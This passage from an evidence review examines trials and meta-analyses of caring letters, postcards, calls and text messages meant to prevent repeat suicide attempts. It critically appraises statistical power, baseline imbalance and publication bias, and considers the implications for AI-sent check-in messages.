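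The odds ratio was 3.67, with a wide confidence interval of 1.0 to 13.1. More people in the contacted group had harmed themselves before (67% against 53%), and more had received psychiatric treatment. Adjusting for such differences did not reduce the odds ratio, but the result was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment accounted for whether people had harmed themselves before but not how often, so it could have missed the kind of imbalance that misled the Christchurch team.

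A trial of 66 people is too small to show that letters and calls triple the odds of self-harm, but the researchers said they could not rule out a real increase. They added that the contact might only have made people more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, and recommended that future trials also ask people directly about self-harm and record adverse effects.

The French team took a different approach and matched the method to the patient. Vaiva, Berrouiguet and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Postcards, Crisis Cards, and Telephone Contact Into a Decision-Making Algorithm*, recruited 1,040 people at 23 hospitals after a suicide attempt. The program, called ALGOS, worked as follows:

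- People who had made their first attempt got a crisis card.
- People with earlier attempts got a phone call between 10 and 21 days after the latest one.
- If staff could not reach someone after three tries, or if the person refused further care or was in crisis, the team sent four handwritten postcards, one a month from the second month to the fifth.

The team also told each patient's family doctor about the program and reported back to the doctor on the calls. ALGOS is the closest of these trials to how an automated system might choose its messages, though people made the calls and wrote the cards.

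Within six months, 12.8% of the ALGOS group had attempted suicide again, compared with 17.2% under usual care. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), and an analysis that estimated the missing outcomes gave p = 0.10. Over 13 months, three people in the ALGOS group and eight in the usual-care group died by suicide, a difference that could also be due to chance. The difference was significant when the researchers counted people they had lost track of together with those who had attempted suicide, but this is partly because people who get calls and cards are easier to find later.

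ALGOS was too small to reliably detect the fall in repetition it observed, so this result is not evidence that it failed. The team had planned for repetition to fall from 17.6% to 9.6%, as it had in the earlier French trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall they saw, they would have needed about 1,030 people in each group, roughly twice as many as they had. It was also hard to improve on the control group's results, because usual care included an emergency follow-up appointment within 24 to 48 hours for people sent home and a referral to a psychiatrist or other doctor, and researchers phoned both groups at six months to ask about new attempts.

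ALGOS gave cards to people after a first attempt because earlier research had suggested that cards helped them, but in the trial by Evans and colleagues that apparent benefit had disappeared by 12 months. This was a weakness in the design, because small subgroup results may be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

Counting people who repeated, rather than episodes, makes the trials easier to compare. Where a trial did not publish an odds ratio, the table gives one calculated from the trial's counts.

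| Trial | Contacted | Usual care | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis cards, Evans and colleagues | 21.6% | 18.8% | 1.19 (0.85 to 1.67) |
| Postcards, Carter and colleagues | 15.1% | 17.3% | 0.85 (0.58 to 1.25) |
| Postcards, Christchurch (unadjusted) | 25.5% | 28.2% | 0.87 (0.53 to 1.43) |
| Greeting cards, Tehran | 3.0% | 5.1% | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.89) |
| Call at one month, France (includes people lost) | 23% | 30% | 0.71 (0.45 to 1.12) |
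| Leaflet, calls and letters, Manchester | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.67 (1.0 to 13.1) |
| ALGOS, Vaiva and colleagues | 12.8% | 17.2% | 0.70 (0.49 to 1.02) |

Chance explains more of the disagreement between these trials than the papers' headlines suggest. Every interval in the table except Manchester's includes an odds ratio of 0.87, so the same small benefit everywhere could have produced nearly all of these results. A mixture of larger benefits and no effect could have done so too. Counting "positive" trials hides this. *Can postdischarge follow-up contacts prevent suicide and suicidal behavior?* (2013) counted five studies with a significant reduction, four with mixed results and two without an effect, and concluded that repeated contact appears to work. Only eight of those 11 were original studies, because the rest were two follow-ups and a secondary analysis. It is better to pool the data,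 as Homan and colleagues did for a wider range of interventions.

Baseline imbalance is the easiest explanation to check if researchers have records of how often each person had harmed themselves before. It accounts for the apparent success in Christchurch. It may have contributed to the results in Newcastle and Manchester, but the published figures are too coarse to tell. Future trials can prevent the problem by randomizing people with many earlier episodes separately from the rest.

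Many researchers favor the idea that contact helps most where people get little other care. The trial results fit this idea fairly well. In Tehran, 72% of the people interviewed had no outpatient follow-up, and the WHO trial took place in hospitals that rarely referred anyone. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2013) tested postcards in 761 people in a city with a case management program and found no significant reduction in attempts over six months (*Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan*). The drop in episodes in Newcastle fits less well, because a psychiatric team there assessed every patient.

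The effect of usual care is hard to separate from the effect of how researchers measured the outcome, because the two varied together. The trials that relied on hospital records (crisis cards, Newcastle, Christchurch and Manchester) found odds ratios of 0.85 or higher, while those that asked people directly (Tehran and France) found 0.57 to 0.71. Contact might mainly prevent attempts that never reach a hospital, or it might make people less willing to admit to an attempt. The second explanation is weaker for ALGOS, where the interviewers did not know which group each person was in and the team also searched hospital records.

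The effect of culture is even harder to isolate. Patients in Tehran reported fewer attempts after receiving cards, but at the Iranian site of the WHO trial, which used calls and visits, attempts rose slightly in the contacted group. Culture cannot be the whole explanation for these results, but it may still matter, because the different types of contact make the two programs hard to compare.

The evidence conflicts on whether people with earlier self-harm benefit. In Britain, they seemed to do worse with a crisis card, while in Tehran, attempts fell only among people who had attempted suicide before. The results by sex were more consistent. In both Newcastle and Tehran, women sent postcards had about half as many repeat episodes as women under usual care, while the number among men was almost the same in both groups. Neither team had planned that analysis, and in Newcastle a direct test found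 no significant difference between the sexes. Still, the pattern appeared in two separate trials, which is a good reason to test it properly in the next one.

The Newcastle and Christchurch cards had nearly the same wording but different results, so wording is unlikely to explain the difference. The Tehran cards differed in text, pictures and the birthday greeting, but that trial also differed in country, usual care and outcome measure. Only the 2006 French trial randomly compared two versions of the contact, and it varied the timing.

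A trial of chatbot check-ins could avoid some of this confusion. The researchers could ask users at the start what care they are receiving, then randomize separately within each group, because users would include both people with a psychiatrist's appointment the next day and people who have told nobody. They would also need permission to check hospital and death records, since a user who stops replying may have recovered, lost interest or died.

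## Emails, text messages and letters at scale, 2013 to 2026

Most of the trials described so far had fewer than a thousand participants. Emails and texts cost almost nothing to send, and a large health system can print and post letters in bulk, so researchers hoped to reach far more people. The US military and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former service members, paid for the three main studies. The email trial was too small to show whether the messages worked. The text message trial found fewer suicide attempts, but no difference in the two outcomes its researchers had treated as most important. The study of letters, sent to more than 100,000 people who had contacted a crisis line, found no link between the letters and suicide attempts.

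### Thirteen emails over two years

*Caring Letters for Military Suicide Prevention* (Luxton, Smolenski and Skopp, 2018) describes an attempt to repeat Motto's trial by email. Between 2012 and 2014, the team recruited psychiatric inpatients at four military and two VA hospitals. Before discharge, a research coordinator interviewed each patient about the good things in their life, such as friends, work, faith and hobbies. The researchers wanted the interview to create a bond between coordinator and patient, and they used the answers to personalize the emails. Patients in the email group received 13 messages over two years. The emails expressed care, listed health services and did not ask for a reply.

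The team planned to enroll 4,730 people but reached only 1,318, partly because ethics and military approvals took from six months to more than a year. Over two years of follow-up, three people in the email group and seven under usual care died by suicide. The ratio of deaths per person-year was 0.42, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.64. This resembles the halving that Motto saw, but ten deaths are too few to tell a large benefit from a moderate harm. The researchers calculated that they had a 25% chance of detecting a halving. Even with all 4,730 people, the chance would have been about 50%, because only about 1% of the usual-care group died by suicide.

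The two groups reported similar numbers of suicide attempts, but the researchers could reach only 32% of participants for the final survey. Hospital records covered nearly all participants and showed slightly more readmissions in the email group (rate ratio 1.13, interval 0.94 to 1.36). Those records included admissions for any reason, so they are a poor measure of suicide risk. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2019) drew no firm conclusions about whether the emails worked and reported no adverse events associated with them.

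### Eleven texts for soldiers and Marines

In a trial published in 2019, Kate Comtois of the University of Washington led a team that tested text messages at three US military bases. The team recruited 658 soldiers and Marines between 2013 and 2016. All had suicidal thoughts at the start, and 44% had attempted suicide before. Half were assigned to receive 11 texts on top of usual care: one on the first day, one after a week, eight more over the year and one on their birthday. A clinician sent the texts and answered any replies.

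The researchers chose two primary outcomes to judge the trial by: suicidal ideation at the follow-up interview, and a "suicide risk incident," meaning a hospital admission or a medical evacuation. The texts had no significant effect on either, or on emergency department visits.

Two secondary outcomes looked better. During the year, 79.6% of the text group had suicidal ideation, compared with 87.7% of the usual-care group. In the text group, 21 of 233 (9.0%) attempted suicide, compared with 34 of 228 (14.9%) in the usual-care group. Comtois called the lower rate of attempts the most significant finding and said the intervention was "ready for prime time" in the University of Washington's *It doesn’t take much for soldiers to feel cared for*.

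That is too strong a conclusion from a secondary result. A trial measures many outcomes, and some will differ between the groups by chance, so researchers choose a primary outcome in advance to avoid picking whichever result looks best afterward. This trial had two primary and three secondary outcomes. If the texts did nothing and the five outcomes were unrelated, testing each with a 5% risk of a false positive would give a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one. The real figure is lower because the outcomes overlap, but it is still well above 5%. A common correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives 1% here, and both favorable results (p = 0.03) would miss that limit. The two results also aren't independent confirmations, because people who attempt suicide have usually had suicidal thoughts as well.

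The result for attempts is fragile in other ways. The published odds ratio is 0.52, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.92. A plain comparison of the counts gives 0.57, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.01, which just includes 1, or no effect. The number of people who had attempted suicide differed by 13 between the groups, while nearly 200 participants were not assessed at 12 months.

There is still a reasonable case that the texts helped. Attempts matter more than a questionnaire score, and the first primary outcome recorded only how people felt around the time of an interview, so it could have missed help during a crisis earlier in the year. But it is easy to think of such an explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing in a new trial with attempts as the primary outcome. That trial would need final assessments from about 470 people in each group if the effect is as large as it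 looked, and from many more if the first estimate was too high.

Charles Hoge of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research praised the trial in an accompanying editorial, but placed it among the many military studies with null or inconclusive results. *Caring Contacts to Prevent Youth Suicide after an Emergency Department Visit*, from Washington University in St. Louis, cites the trial as showing that texts cut the odds of ideation by 44% and of attempts by 48%. Those figures are misleading on their own, because the trial's primary outcomes showed no effect.

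### Letters to 100,000 crisis-line callers

The Veterans Crisis Line answers calls, texts and online chats from veterans in distress. In June 2020 it began sending letters to people who had contacted it and mailed 543,353 in the first year, according to Boston University's *Sending ‘Caring Letters’ to Prevent Veteran Suicide*.

Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) evaluated the program in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*. They randomly assigned 102,709 veterans to receive nine cards over a year, signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran (a "peer"). Everyone in this comparison was due to receive letters, so it could show which signature worked better but not whether the letters worked.

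To study the letters themselves, the researchers compared 87,926 people who were sent them with 139,576 records of contacts by veterans who were not. The comparison group came largely from the period before the program. This part of the study was observational, meaning that chance did not decide who got letters, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The hazard ratios below adjust for the differences that the researchers could measure:

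| Within 12 months | No letters | Letters | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 7.8% | 7.7% | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09) |
| Death from any cause | 4.0% | 4.4% | 1.07 (0.96 to 1.18) |
| Outpatient mental health care | 75.1% | 70.9% | 1.19 (1.17 to 1.22) |
| Inpatient mental health care | 12.2% | 10.9% | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) |

A smaller share of the letters group used outpatient care, but after adjustment the group started using it at a higher rate (hazard ratio 1.19). The results differ because the adjusted ratio estimates how the group would compare with similar veterans who called in similar conditions. Fewer people in the letters group had used outpatient care in the year before they contacted the line (58% against 65%), and all of them contacted it during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted health care.

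It is hard to know how well the adjustment worked. Reger and colleagues dated the start of the pandemic to March 2020, and the letters began in June, so much of their data on pandemic care without letters probably came from people who called in those three months. If care became easier to get later on, that recovery could look like an effect of the letters. The researchers considered a stronger method, which compares how two groups change over time, but dropped it because it requires the groups to have been following parallel trends, and they had not been.

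The results on inpatient care are harder to interpret. In the study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Are Caring Letters from other Veterans or counselors more effective* (2020), the team predicted fewer psychiatric admissions among people who got letters. After adjustment, it found more. The letters may have encouraged people to accept help they needed, or the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

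For suicide attempts, the raw and adjusted figures agree. If the comparison is fair, the interval rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The letters could still have prevented more attempts than the records suggest, because the VA identifies attempts from its own medical records and its clinicians' reports. If the letters brought more veterans into care, the VA would have learned of attempts it would otherwise have missed.

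The letters' timing may also have limited their effect. Boston University reports that suicide rates are particularly high in the month after someone contacts the line, and the first scheduled letter went out only after that month. In Comtois' trial, the first text arrived on the first day.

The registry entry also describes a better test, which would avoid the problems caused by the pandemic. When veterans finished their year of letters and then contacted the line again, the team randomly assigned half of them to receive three more letters and the other half none. The main aim is to see whether the extra letters lead more people to use outpatient mental health care. The test covers only people who had already received a year of letters.

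### The missing results on deaths

Reger and colleagues counted deaths from all causes but did not report suicides separately. The University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* reported in April 2024 that the researchers were about to begin a study of suicide deaths. According to the registry entry, national data on causes of death take about two years to arrive. The first group's year of letters ended by mid-2022, so the data for that year should have been ready around the end of 2024. The team does not appear to have published the result by early December 2026.

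A later analysis covered 186,514 people who had contacted the line. According to MDedge's *What Effect Can a ‘Caring Message’ Intervention Have?*, it again found no link between letters and either deaths from all causes or suicide-related events, which include attempts and other self-harm. Letters were again associated with more use of outpatient mental health care among veterans with and without signs of high psychiatric risk. Because the analysis studied the same program, it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

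The study of suicide deaths would be large enough to find effects that every trial so far could have missed. If 0.4% of callers died by suicide within a year, the rate among veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, researchers using groups the size of those in the 2024 paper would almost certainly detect a 30% fall in suicides. But they would still be comparing people who called at different times, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve.

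The VA has meanwhile extended the letters to veterans whose records no longer carry a high-risk flag. A separate ISRCTN entry describes a study comparing these veterans with veterans who got no letters.

### Who signs the message

The crisis-line study randomly assigned a very large number of veterans to receive letters signed by either a clinician or a peer. Within a year, 7.6% of the clinician group and 7.4% of the peer group attempted suicide. After adjustment, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.5. Deaths and use of care were also nearly identical in the two groups.

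The sender may still matter. If the letters had no effect on attempts, changing the signature could not have made a difference. The VA study also compared two signatories the veterans had never met, both real people who worked with a service the veterans had contacted. Motto's patients, by contrast, heard from someone who had interviewed them for hours, and Luxton's patients had met a member of the team.

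A trial in Idaho comes closer to testing whether it helps to know the sender. Veeva's *Mental Health Among Patients, Providers, and Staff During the COVID-19 Era* describes the trial as comparing two versions of caring texts, one of which began with an introductory phone call. The trial aimed to reduce loneliness and mental distress, so it may not show whether a call would prevent suicide attempts.

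Holman, Steinberg and colleagues (2022) tested the wording of check-in messages in *Caring Contacts to Reduce Psychiatric Morbidity Following Hospitalization During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They randomly assigned 100 people leaving a psychiatric unit in Toronto to one of two sets of three messages, which nearly everyone chose to receive by email. Both sets contained emergency resources and a link to a symptom questionnaire, but only one included words of hope and encouragement.

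Symptoms worsened in both groups after discharge, with no significant difference between them. By day 4, suicidal ideation had worsened 73% less in the group that got the kind words, a difference of about a tenth of a point on a single question scored from 1 to 4. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but it gives little support to the idea that a few warm sentences are enough.

The VA letters are a closer precedent for AI systems than Motto's because staff sent them from templates, on a fixed schedule, to people they had never met. Much of the personal relationship was already gone before software wrote any of the messages. Smaller programs also separate the named sender from the person who sends the messages. In *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and appropriateness of treatment engagement strategies*, a research coordinator sent messages to 59 patients on behalf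 of their treatment team.

None of these studies compared a message from a person with one that was openly from a machine. A trial could keep the text and schedule the same and randomize only the sender: a clinician the user has met, a clinician they have not met, or an AI system identified as such. It should also include a group that gets no messages. Otherwise, as in the VA study, researchers could find no difference between senders and still not know whether any of the messages helped.

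### Whether the recipient can reply

Two-way texts let people say that something is wrong. In Comtois' trial, just under 14% of replies mentioned difficulty or adversity. Amanda Kerbrat, a research scientist at the University of Washington, said the service members who sent these replies felt better after a few exchanges with a clinician. Five people wrote that they were suicidal, and a clinician phoned them immediately.

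Of the 329 people assigned to receive texts, five (about 1.5%) reported being suicidal. If the 102,709 veterans in the crisis-line study had received two-way texts, about 1,560 of them would have reported being suicidal within a year at the same rate, or roughly four a day. The real number could be quite different, because the estimate is based on only five people.

Staff would also have to read all the replies to find the urgent ones. Few people would expect a same-night answer to a letter, which takes days to arrive, but someone who texts at 3 a.m. may expect one within minutes. A service that invites replies therefore needs staff on duty around the clock, or it must tell people when nobody is reading and where else to get help.

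Many services avoid this work by blocking replies. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP) explains that studies have used two-way messages, while services typically send one-way texts because they are simpler and cheaper. Services may therefore be relying on evidence for a version they don't use. AFSP is funding a trial called SPRING to find out whether the difference matters.

Radin (2023), in *The SPRING Trial*, sets out the plan for patients of an Idaho health system who report suicidal thoughts or behavior on a screening questionnaire. The trial randomly assigns them to one of three groups:

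- The two-way group gets 25 texts over a year. Follow-up specialists at the state's crisis hotline write individual answers to any replies.
- The one-way group also gets 25 texts, but the system blocks incoming messages. Participants learn this before they agree to take part.
- The third group gets the best usual care available, without the texts.

Radin expected both one-way and two-way texts to work better than usual care, and two-way texts to work better than one-way texts but need more resources. A copy of the trial's registry record on Syfrah (2023) lists 854 participants and a completion date of March 31, 2026. The researchers do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

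SPRING has about 285 people in each group, which is too few to measure the effect on suicide attempts reliably. Even if attempts fell as much as they did in Comtois' trial, the result would be statistically significant only about 60% of the time. The primary outcome is a questionnaire score for suicidal behavior over the year, which combines planning with actual and interrupted attempts. This score may detect smaller changes, but it could improve even if the number of attempts did not fall.

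The two-way and one-way texts also differ in wording, not only in whether people can reply. One sample two-way text ends "I'm here for you," while a sample one-way text says that the sender and recipient don't know each other and suggests contacting the 988 crisis line. If the two-way group does better, the warmer wording could be part of the reason.

AFSP projects that sending caring contacts widely could cut US suicide deaths by 10% to 20%. The crisis-line study does not support a projection that large, since it found no fall in suicide attempts among nearly 88,000 people sent letters. Two-way texts might work better than letters, but SPRING is far too small to show an effect on deaths.

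An earlier Idaho trial, SPARC, compared two-way caring messages with phone calls. Researchers had never tested the two against each other, according to Radin, Shaw and colleagues in *Comparative effectiveness of safety planning intervention with instrumental support calls (ISC)*. All patients first made a plan for coping and finding support. One group then had a phone conversation with a hotline specialist and received 25 texts or emails over a year. The other group was offered up to about six calls, mostly within three months, in which a specialist assessed their risk, went over the plan and suggested services.

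The registry record copied by Syfrah (2021) lists 1,520 participants and a completion date of July 2024. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. SPARC had no group without follow-up, so if both groups improve equally, the calls and texts may have worked equally well or not at all. Such a result would still help a hotline choose between calls and texts if it has already decided to offer one of them.

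Both Idaho trials accept people aged 12 and over, but there is little evidence specific to adolescents. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* (Thomas, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) describes how a hospital set up texts for young people after discharge, but it was not a trial of whether the texts work. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* is the protocol for a randomized trial in which young people receive 28 to 30 texts over a year. Some texts mark local events, birthdays or the anniversary of a loss, and staff can also write individual replies.

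An AI system could answer every reply at any hour for very little money. That would remove the main reason services choose one-way texts, but it would also replace the clinicians or hotline specialists who answered in these trials. Wright, Evanson and colleagues (2025) say in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* that one person can exchange messages with hundreds of recipients, and that community members without clinical training can do this work.

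Their own trial, of texts to 510 veterans and service members under stress, may help explain how the messages work, if they do. It measures whether recipients come to feel more connected to others and more valued by them, and results are expected in winter 2027. A machine might do nearly as well if people benefit mainly from a reminder of where to find help, but a fluent automated answer may not have the same effect if they benefit because they believe somebody has thought of them.

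The replies in SPRING come from people, so even if the trial finds that two-way texts work better, an AI company would still need to compare human replies with automated ones that users know are automated. If one-way texts work just as well, a company could send a brief message without opening a conversation.

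## What the pooled trials show by 2026

Few of the trials described so far were large enough to be conclusive alone. A meta-analysis combines such trials into a single estimate, and several teams have published one on brief contact since 2015. In March 2026, Homan and colleagues reported the newest result, which is among the most favorable: people who received a brief intervention after a suicide attempt had 28% lower odds of another attempt. But about half of their trials tested short courses of psychotherapy, and reviews limited to messages, cards and calls mostly reached more cautious conclusions.

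### How a meta-analysis works

Researchers search for every trial that meets a set of rules and take the same outcome from each. They then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise trials. (For odds ratios they average the logarithms, so that a halving and a doubling cancel out.)

Three trials from earlier sections show why the weights matter. The odds ratios for repeat self-harm or attempts were 0.85 for the Newcastle postcards, 0.70 for the French ALGOS program and 3.67 for the Manchester pilot. Weighted by precision, the pooled odds ratio is 0.82, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.06. Manchester gets only about 4% of the weight because it had just 66 patients. An unweighted average would be 1.74, which would suggest serious harm.

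That calculation assumes that contact has the same true effect everywhere. A random-effects meta-analysis instead assumes that the effect varies from place to place, and estimates the average. When trial results conflict, this method weights the trials more equally and widens the interval. Manchester's share of the weight rises to about 13%, and the pooled odds ratio becomes roughly 0.95, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.6. Most teams in this field use random effects, because a crisis card in Bristol and a year of phone calls in Chennai are unlikely to work equally well.

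Reviewers also report I², the share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. It is about 67% in this example. A high value means the average may be a poor guide to any one program.

### The verdicts before 2026

In 2015, Milner and colleagues pooled trials of letters, cards and calls. Across 11 trials with 8,485 people, the odds ratio for any repeat self-harm or suicide attempt was 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.04. The estimated reduction was larger in trials with a high risk of bias, where the odds ratio was 0.52, than in the rest, where it was 0.92. In trials from high-income countries, the odds ratio was 0.95.

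The result for the number of repeat episodes looked much better. Across three postcard trials, in Newcastle, Christchurch and Tehran, the rate was 34% lower in the contacted groups. But 24 women accounted for the whole difference in Newcastle, and the difference in Christchurch disappeared once the researchers adjusted for earlier visits. The three results agreed closely in the meta-analysis, but would have been very unlikely to if the team had used the adjusted Christchurch figure. Pooling the trials made the estimate more precise but did not correct the imbalance between the groups.

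The team pooled five trials that recorded 72 deaths by suicide. The odds ratio was 0.58, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 1.38. The team advised against widespread use of brief contact and called for larger trials.

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health care, reached a similar conclusion. Its 2016 review, *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm in adults*, found that remote contact did not appear to reduce repeat self-harm. The 2021 update, *Psychosocial interventions for adults who self-harm*, covered 76 trials of many treatments and found no clear evidence that remote contact had an effect. The evidence was more positive for some psychological therapies, including those based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on patterns of thinking and behavior.

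Skopp and colleagues asked a narrower question, the one closest to check-ins by message. They included only trials of caring contacts similar to Motto's letters, and found six, with 6,218 people in four countries. Contact appeared to protect against suicide attempts in the first year. The results for deaths in that year were compatible with either an increase or a decrease. Britton and colleagues add that after two years, two of these trials had found a lower risk of suicide and one had found a higher risk.

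Quinlivan and colleagues (2025) assessed 23 reviews relevant to hospital psychiatry and judged only two, both from Cochrane, to be of high quality. They rated most of the others "critically low," often because the reviews did not list the studies they had excluded or had not registered a plan in advance. Brief contact was most consistently linked to fewer attempts when it included safety planning, in which a patient and a clinician write down warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. The findings for remote contact alone were mixed.

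One of those 23 reviews, by Azizi and colleagues, was more favorable. It pooled 19 trials of brief contact, with 13,715 participants in total, and found that repeat attempts were 4 percentage points less common in the contacted groups. Quinlivan's team placed the review in the critically low category.

### The 2026 review

Homan and colleagues searched for randomized trials up to June 2025 in adults aged 18 to 65 who had sought treatment after a suicide attempt. They found 36 and could pool 33:

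| Outcome | Trials | Pooled result (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat suicide attempt | 23 | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) | 57% |
| Suicidal ideation | 15 | Standardized difference −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.05) | 63% |
| Self-harm | 4 | Odds ratio 0.66 (0.22 to 1.97) | 81% |
| Entering mental health care | 6 | Odds ratio 2.25 (0.71 to 7.17) | 90% |

The result for repeat attempts covers an average of 10 months. When the team left out each trial in turn, the odds ratio stayed between 0.68 and 0.78 and remained significant, so the result did not depend on any single trial. Leaving out the trials with a high risk of bias also hardly changed the result. The benefit showed no clear sign of fading.

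The effect on suicidal ideation is small. With a standardized difference of 0.20, a randomly chosen person from the contacted group would have about a 56% chance of scoring better than one from the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Homan and colleagues report that this benefit faded over time. However, the slope they print has the same negative sign as the benefit, which read literally would mean that the effect grew. They may have reversed the scale for that analysis, but the claim of fading needs checking against the data.

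The results for self-harm and entering care are too imprecise to support a conclusion. Both intervals include a large benefit and some harm.

Missing trials could change the main result. Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the published trials may look better than the full set. Researchers check for this by plotting each trial's result against its precision. Without publication bias, the small trials should scatter evenly around the average. If one side has too few trials, a method called trim-and-fill adds imaginary ones to balance it and recalculates the average. Here it added four unfavorable trials, and the odds ratio moved to 0.84, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.15.

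Homan and colleagues gave this correction little weight because trim-and-fill is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, and because a separate test for missing trials was not significant (p = 0.14). These are fair reasons not to treat 0.84 as the true figure. But with only 23 trials, such tests often fail to detect missing ones, and a few unpublished results would be enough to make the benefit uncertain.

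Differences between the trials are a further reason for caution. The first trial of one program, with about three therapy sessions and six later contacts, found 80% fewer attempts over two years. Two later trials, one of which compared the program with crisis counseling, found no benefit. An average of such results is a poor guide to how well the program would work at another hospital.

The paper's abstract rates the evidence for its main finding, on repeat attempts, as moderate in certainty, but the results section rates the evidence for every outcome as low or very low. Seven of the 36 trials had a high risk of bias, and another 22 raised some concerns.

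Whether brief interventions can reduce repeat suicide attempts is still an open question, because correcting for missing trials weakens the result so much. Laura Hemming's appraisal for The Mental Elf, *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, goes too far in concluding that researchers should now ask only how they do it. Hemming also writes that the review by Homan and colleagues suggests structured interventions can save lives, but the review did not pool deaths and included only one trial, the WHO trial, for its effect on deaths.

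### Why this does not settle the matter for messages

Of the 36 trials, 17 tested brief psychotherapy, averaging five sessions of about 80 minutes each. Four combined therapy sessions with later contact, only 11 tested remote contact such as calls, cards and letters, and four tested something else. Only one trial used digital technology, an online worksheet for planning how to cope with urges to self-harm, so the review contains no trial of text messages or emails alone.

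The 36 trials also omit most of the best-known message trials, including Motto's letters, the postcards in Newcastle, Christchurch and Tehran, and the US military's emails and texts. They probably failed the entry rules, since some included teenagers and others accepted people who had not attempted suicide.

Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate for remote contact because, they write, no eligible trials were available. This conflicts with the rest of their paper, which lists 10 of the 11 remote-contact trials among those that aimed to reduce repeat attempts. Of the 23 trials in their main result, nine are also in a separate analysis of psychotherapy and four in one of combined programs. At most two of the remaining 10 can come from the "something else" category, so at least eight must be remote-contact trials.

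The 10 trials that tested neither psychotherapy nor a combined program may have done slightly better than the psychotherapy trials. The odds ratio was 0.75 for psychotherapy and 0.96 for the combined programs, neither of them significant. Both are above the overall 0.72, so the other 10 trials must have averaged less than that, about 0.67 by a rough calculation. This weakens the simplest objection to the overall result, that psychotherapy produced the whole benefit.

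The review still does not show that messages work. Two of the remote-contact trials compared phone calls with face-to-face follow-up, so they tested one kind of contact against another. Others relied on a trained caller who could change a patient's care. The review supports offering some form of brief help after a suicide attempt, but it cannot show how much a written message contributes. Skopp and colleagues chose trials better suited to that question, but they had only six.

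Meta-analyses of self-guided digital programs provide little evidence about the effect of an unrequested message, because users work through these programs by themselves. Britton and colleagues describe one that found less suicidal ideation among users of programs designed specifically to address suicide, but no significant reduction with programs aimed at other psychiatric symptoms. A second review found the evidence insufficient.

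### What the odds ratios mean in people

Suppose 15% of people would attempt suicide again within a year under usual care. Their odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.72 gives odds of 0.127, which correspond to a risk of 11.3%, or 3.7 percentage points lower. A service would therefore have to reach 27 people to prevent one from attempting suicide again.

| Estimate | Odds ratio | Risk with contact | People reached for one fewer to reattempt |
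|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 review | 0.72 | 11.3% | 27 |
| 2026 review, corrected for missing trials | 0.84 | 12.9% | 48 |
| 2015 meta-analysis of letters, cards and calls | 0.87 | 13.3% | 59 |

All three numbers are uncertain. The interval around 0.72 runs from one fewer person reattempting per 16 reached to one fewer per 156. The interval around the corrected figure runs from one fewer per 19 to one more per 53.

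The benefit depends as much on people's starting risk as on the odds ratio. If 5% of people would attempt suicide without check-ins, an odds ratio of 0.72 means one fewer person attempts it for every 74 reached. If 1% would, it means one fewer for every 360. A chatbot that wrote to a broad group of distressed users would probably be reaching people whose risk is closer to 1% than 5%, and nobody has shown that the odds ratio from hospital patients applies to them. For each attempt prevented, many more people would also be exposed to any harm from the messages, such as upsetting someone who was not thinking about suicide.

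### How contact might work

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for how contact might help. It may provide support, so that people feel less alone, teach them where to get help, or give them an easy route back to care they had left or refused. In the papers Milner and colleagues reviewed, researchers usually proposed a mechanism in the introduction or discussion without measuring it, so they may have chosen some of these explanations to fit their results.

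Support is the most popular explanation, and there is indirect evidence for it. Among people hospitalized after a suicide attempt, those who felt closer to family and friends were less likely to attempt suicide again within a year. But this does not show that a postcard from a hospital provides that closeness. In the Tehran trial, people who did not believe the cards helped were almost twice as likely to report suicidal thoughts as those who believed the cards helped at least a little. Believing in the cards may have made them work, or people who were still suicidal may have reasonably concluded that the cards weren't helping.

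The evidence on knowledge is more direct and less encouraging. At the Iranian site of the WHO trial, contact improved people's attitudes toward seeking help from services, relatives and friends, but attempts did not fall. In an Australian trial of postcards for 165 young people, more than half of the recipients said they had used the sources of help described on the cards, but the cards had no significant effect on attempts. Both trials were small, so they could have missed a real benefit. Milner and colleagues also cite research finding that suicidal people knew roughly as much about mental health problems and treatment as everyone else, which would leave them less to learn from a card.

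Only the VA's letters program has measured on a large scale whether contact leads people back to care. MDedge reports that the program was associated with more outpatient care but not with fewer deaths. Britton and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of single-session interventions with follow-up that found both fewer attempts and more people entering care. Homan and colleagues found clear evidence only of fewer attempts. More care and fewer attempts or deaths do not always appear together, so it is hard to argue that one causes the other.

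Another idea is that people learn different ways of coping. The Newcastle team suggested this to explain why the gap in repeat episodes continued after the postcards stopped, but they did not measure coping.

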